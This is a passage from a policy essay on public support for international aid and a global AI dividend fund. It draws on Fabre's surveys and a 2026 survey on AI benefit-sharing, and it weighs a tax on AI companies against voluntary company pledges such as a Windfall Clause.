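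*Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) extended the work to 12,001 people in eleven rich countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. A new version of the climate scheme question made price increases clearer, and acceptance was lower, at 55 percent overall and 49 percent in the United States. Taxes on the very rich had much more support, with 81 percent accepting a 2 percent minimum tax on billionaires' wealth and around 70 percent accepting a wealth tax on millionaires that would send 30 percent of its revenue to low-income countries. Acceptance of the millionaire tax was only about 6 points lower if just some countries joined.

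"Acceptance" here leaves out people who said they were indifferent, which makes support look stronger than it is. Across ten international policies, an average of 51 percent of respondents were in favour, 21 percent were opposed and more than a quarter were indifferent. Leaving out the indifferent answers raises support to 71 percent. Having half the public in favour and a fifth against is still a good position for any policy.

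People were less sure about giving cash to everyone. Asked how to get money to the poor in low-income countries, 49 percent called cash for parents, disabled people and the elderly a right way or the best way. For unconditional cash to every household, 34 percent said the same and 33 percent called it a wrong way. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports a survey that found 73.5 percent support in OECD countries for giving 0.5 percent of GDP as aid, and 70.7 percent if the money goes directly to people. The difference may arise because the second survey question specifies an amount, while the first compares several methods. A fund that wanted to avoid this disagreement could start with children and the elderly.

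### What people want from an AI fund

Neither of Fabre's surveys asked about AI, but a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries did. The Collective Intelligence Project ran it with the Windfall Trust and described it in *Built on Shared Knowledge*. The Windfall Trust also published Yelizarova's proposal for a global fund.

Of the respondents, 46 percent thought people should share in AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and only 13 percent mentioned the use of people's personal data. Most respondents wanted to give priority to people in need, although the argument from shared knowledge might suggest equal payments. Sixty-four percent wanted a fund to serve the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 55 percent preferred larger payments to fewer people in need over small payments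 to many.

When asked what they would want for their own community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of respondents chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people and 9 percent chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects the answers differ because people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. This is plausible, since 56 percent distrusted their government and nearly half named corruption as a worry about such a fund. But the questions also involve different providers, and a person can reasonably want her own government to build a clinic while doubting that a distant fund would know where to put one.

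Respondents also preferred a society with guaranteed jobs to one with a guaranteed income, by 52 percent to 39 percent. A dividend of $100 a year would not require that choice, but the result is a reason not to present the dividend as a substitute for employment.

The survey is a poor guide to what whole populations think. The organisers recruited an average of 16 people from each of the 64 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the respondents, 67 percent were under 35, and nearly all came across AI at least once a week. People in extreme poverty, who would receive the money first, are almost certainly missing. The published results cover how a fund should work but do not show what an American taxpayer would give up to pay for it.

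### Popular, but nobody's priority

Governments can cut aid by a quarter and face little protest, which is odd if voters support redistribution across borders. One common explanation is that voters misjudge how much aid their country gives. In polls by KFF, an American health research group, Americans on average think foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget, when it has usually taken about 1 percent. Fabre and colleagues likewise found that most people overestimate their country's aid.

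This can't be the whole explanation. Most people who did not learn the true figure still wanted at least as much aid as they believed their country was giving. Fabre cites an earlier study with a similar result in most donor countries. Overestimating aid may also make cuts hard to notice. A voter who thinks aid takes a quarter of the budget will not notice a fall from 1 percent to half a percent.

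A better explanation is that few people care much about the subject. Before respondents could guess the survey's topic, Fabre asked some of them what worried them, what they wanted or which important issue the public debate neglected. About a third of the answers on worries and wishes concerned money or the cost of living. Global inequality hardly ever came up. When he asked others to name the greatest injustice, only about 3 percent mentioned global inequality.

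People also give less when they have more alternatives. In the 2023 surveys, respondents who split the revenue of a global wealth tax between low-income countries and domestic services gave low-income countries about a third. In 2025, when low-income countries competed with four domestic uses, their share fell to 17.5 percent. This is still generous, since an even split would have been 20 percent. But a real budget has hundreds of items, most with organised defenders.

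When people chose between random political programmes, a promise to cut development aid made a programme 4 percentage points less likely to win. This penalty is smaller than the 6-point effect of an average policy. A politician could cut aid and more than make up for the lost support with a popular promise on housing or health care.

Many voters would also rather someone else paid for aid. In the 2023 surveys, people who favoured more aid strongly preferred to fund it with higher taxes on the wealthiest. In 2025, 41 percent agreed that their own taxes should go towards solving global problems and 28 percent disagreed. Governments fund aid from general taxation, so its popularity in surveys partly reflects support for a way of funding it that they don't offer. A tax on a few very profitable AI companies would be closer to what these voters prefer, though their support might weaken if the companies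 argued that it would raise prices or eliminate jobs.

Respondents typically underestimated their own country's support for the global climate scheme by 16 points, and in Japan and the European countries most people wrongly thought that a majority opposed it. Fabre suggests that politicians may make the same mistake, but he surveyed only the public. He also tested whether people support such policies only because they seem unlikely to be adopted. Respondents who read about real negotiations on global taxes and funds were slightly more supportive than others, which is evidence against that explanation.

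Weak but broad support would make a dividend easier to start than to keep. Few voters would object strongly to sending a share of an AI tax abroad, or to a finance minister later taking the money back. Even Alaskans, who notice when their own dividend shrinks, have not been able to stop the cuts.

### A tax or a company pledge

Dylan Matthews thinks this problem is serious enough that he prefers a promise by the companies to a tax. In his 2023 Vox article *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, he predicts that if Congress taxed very large AI profits, at most 1 percent of the proceeds would reach poor people abroad. A company that had signed a Windfall Clause could pay people anywhere. He wants the money paid as a monthly basic income, starting in the poorest countries that have decent payment systems.

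His figure is a guess, but American budgets support it. Aid has usually been about 1 percent of federal spending, and in 2025 it was $29.0 billion, less than half of 1 percent. The plans for a national AI fund also fit his prediction because they would pay only citizens. If a tax raised $100 billion a year and 1 percent went abroad, each person in extreme poverty would get about $1.18. Each would get about $21 if Congress followed Fabre's respondents and sent 17.5 percent, but nothing in the history of American aid suggests that it would send that much.

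But a company can take back a promise, as OpenAI did after Matthews wrote about it. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the company. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its investors hope, most of the money the cap had reserved for the nonprofit will go to other shareholders.

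Even an unreliable pledge can be worth more to the world's poor than a tax that sends 1 percent of its revenue abroad. Suppose a company promises them $10 billion a year, while a tax would raise $100 billion and send them $1 billion. The pledge is worth more on average if the chance that the company keeps it is above 10 percent. It is less useful to a family that has to plan, because they can't rely on a 10 percent chance of a large payment to cover school fees. The comparison also assumes that the company names the world's poor as the recipients, which Anthropic has not done.

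The choice is also less stark than Matthews makes it, because a government can tax AI companies for domestic purposes while the companies give shares to a fund for people abroad. Heavily taxed companies, though, will have less to give and a good excuse for giving less. The timing of the gift matters more than whether it is voluntary. OpenAI's nonprofit lost its claim to future profits but still has its shares. A company that promises part of its future profits can reconsider every year until they arrive, but it has little power to take back shares it has already given to an independent trust.
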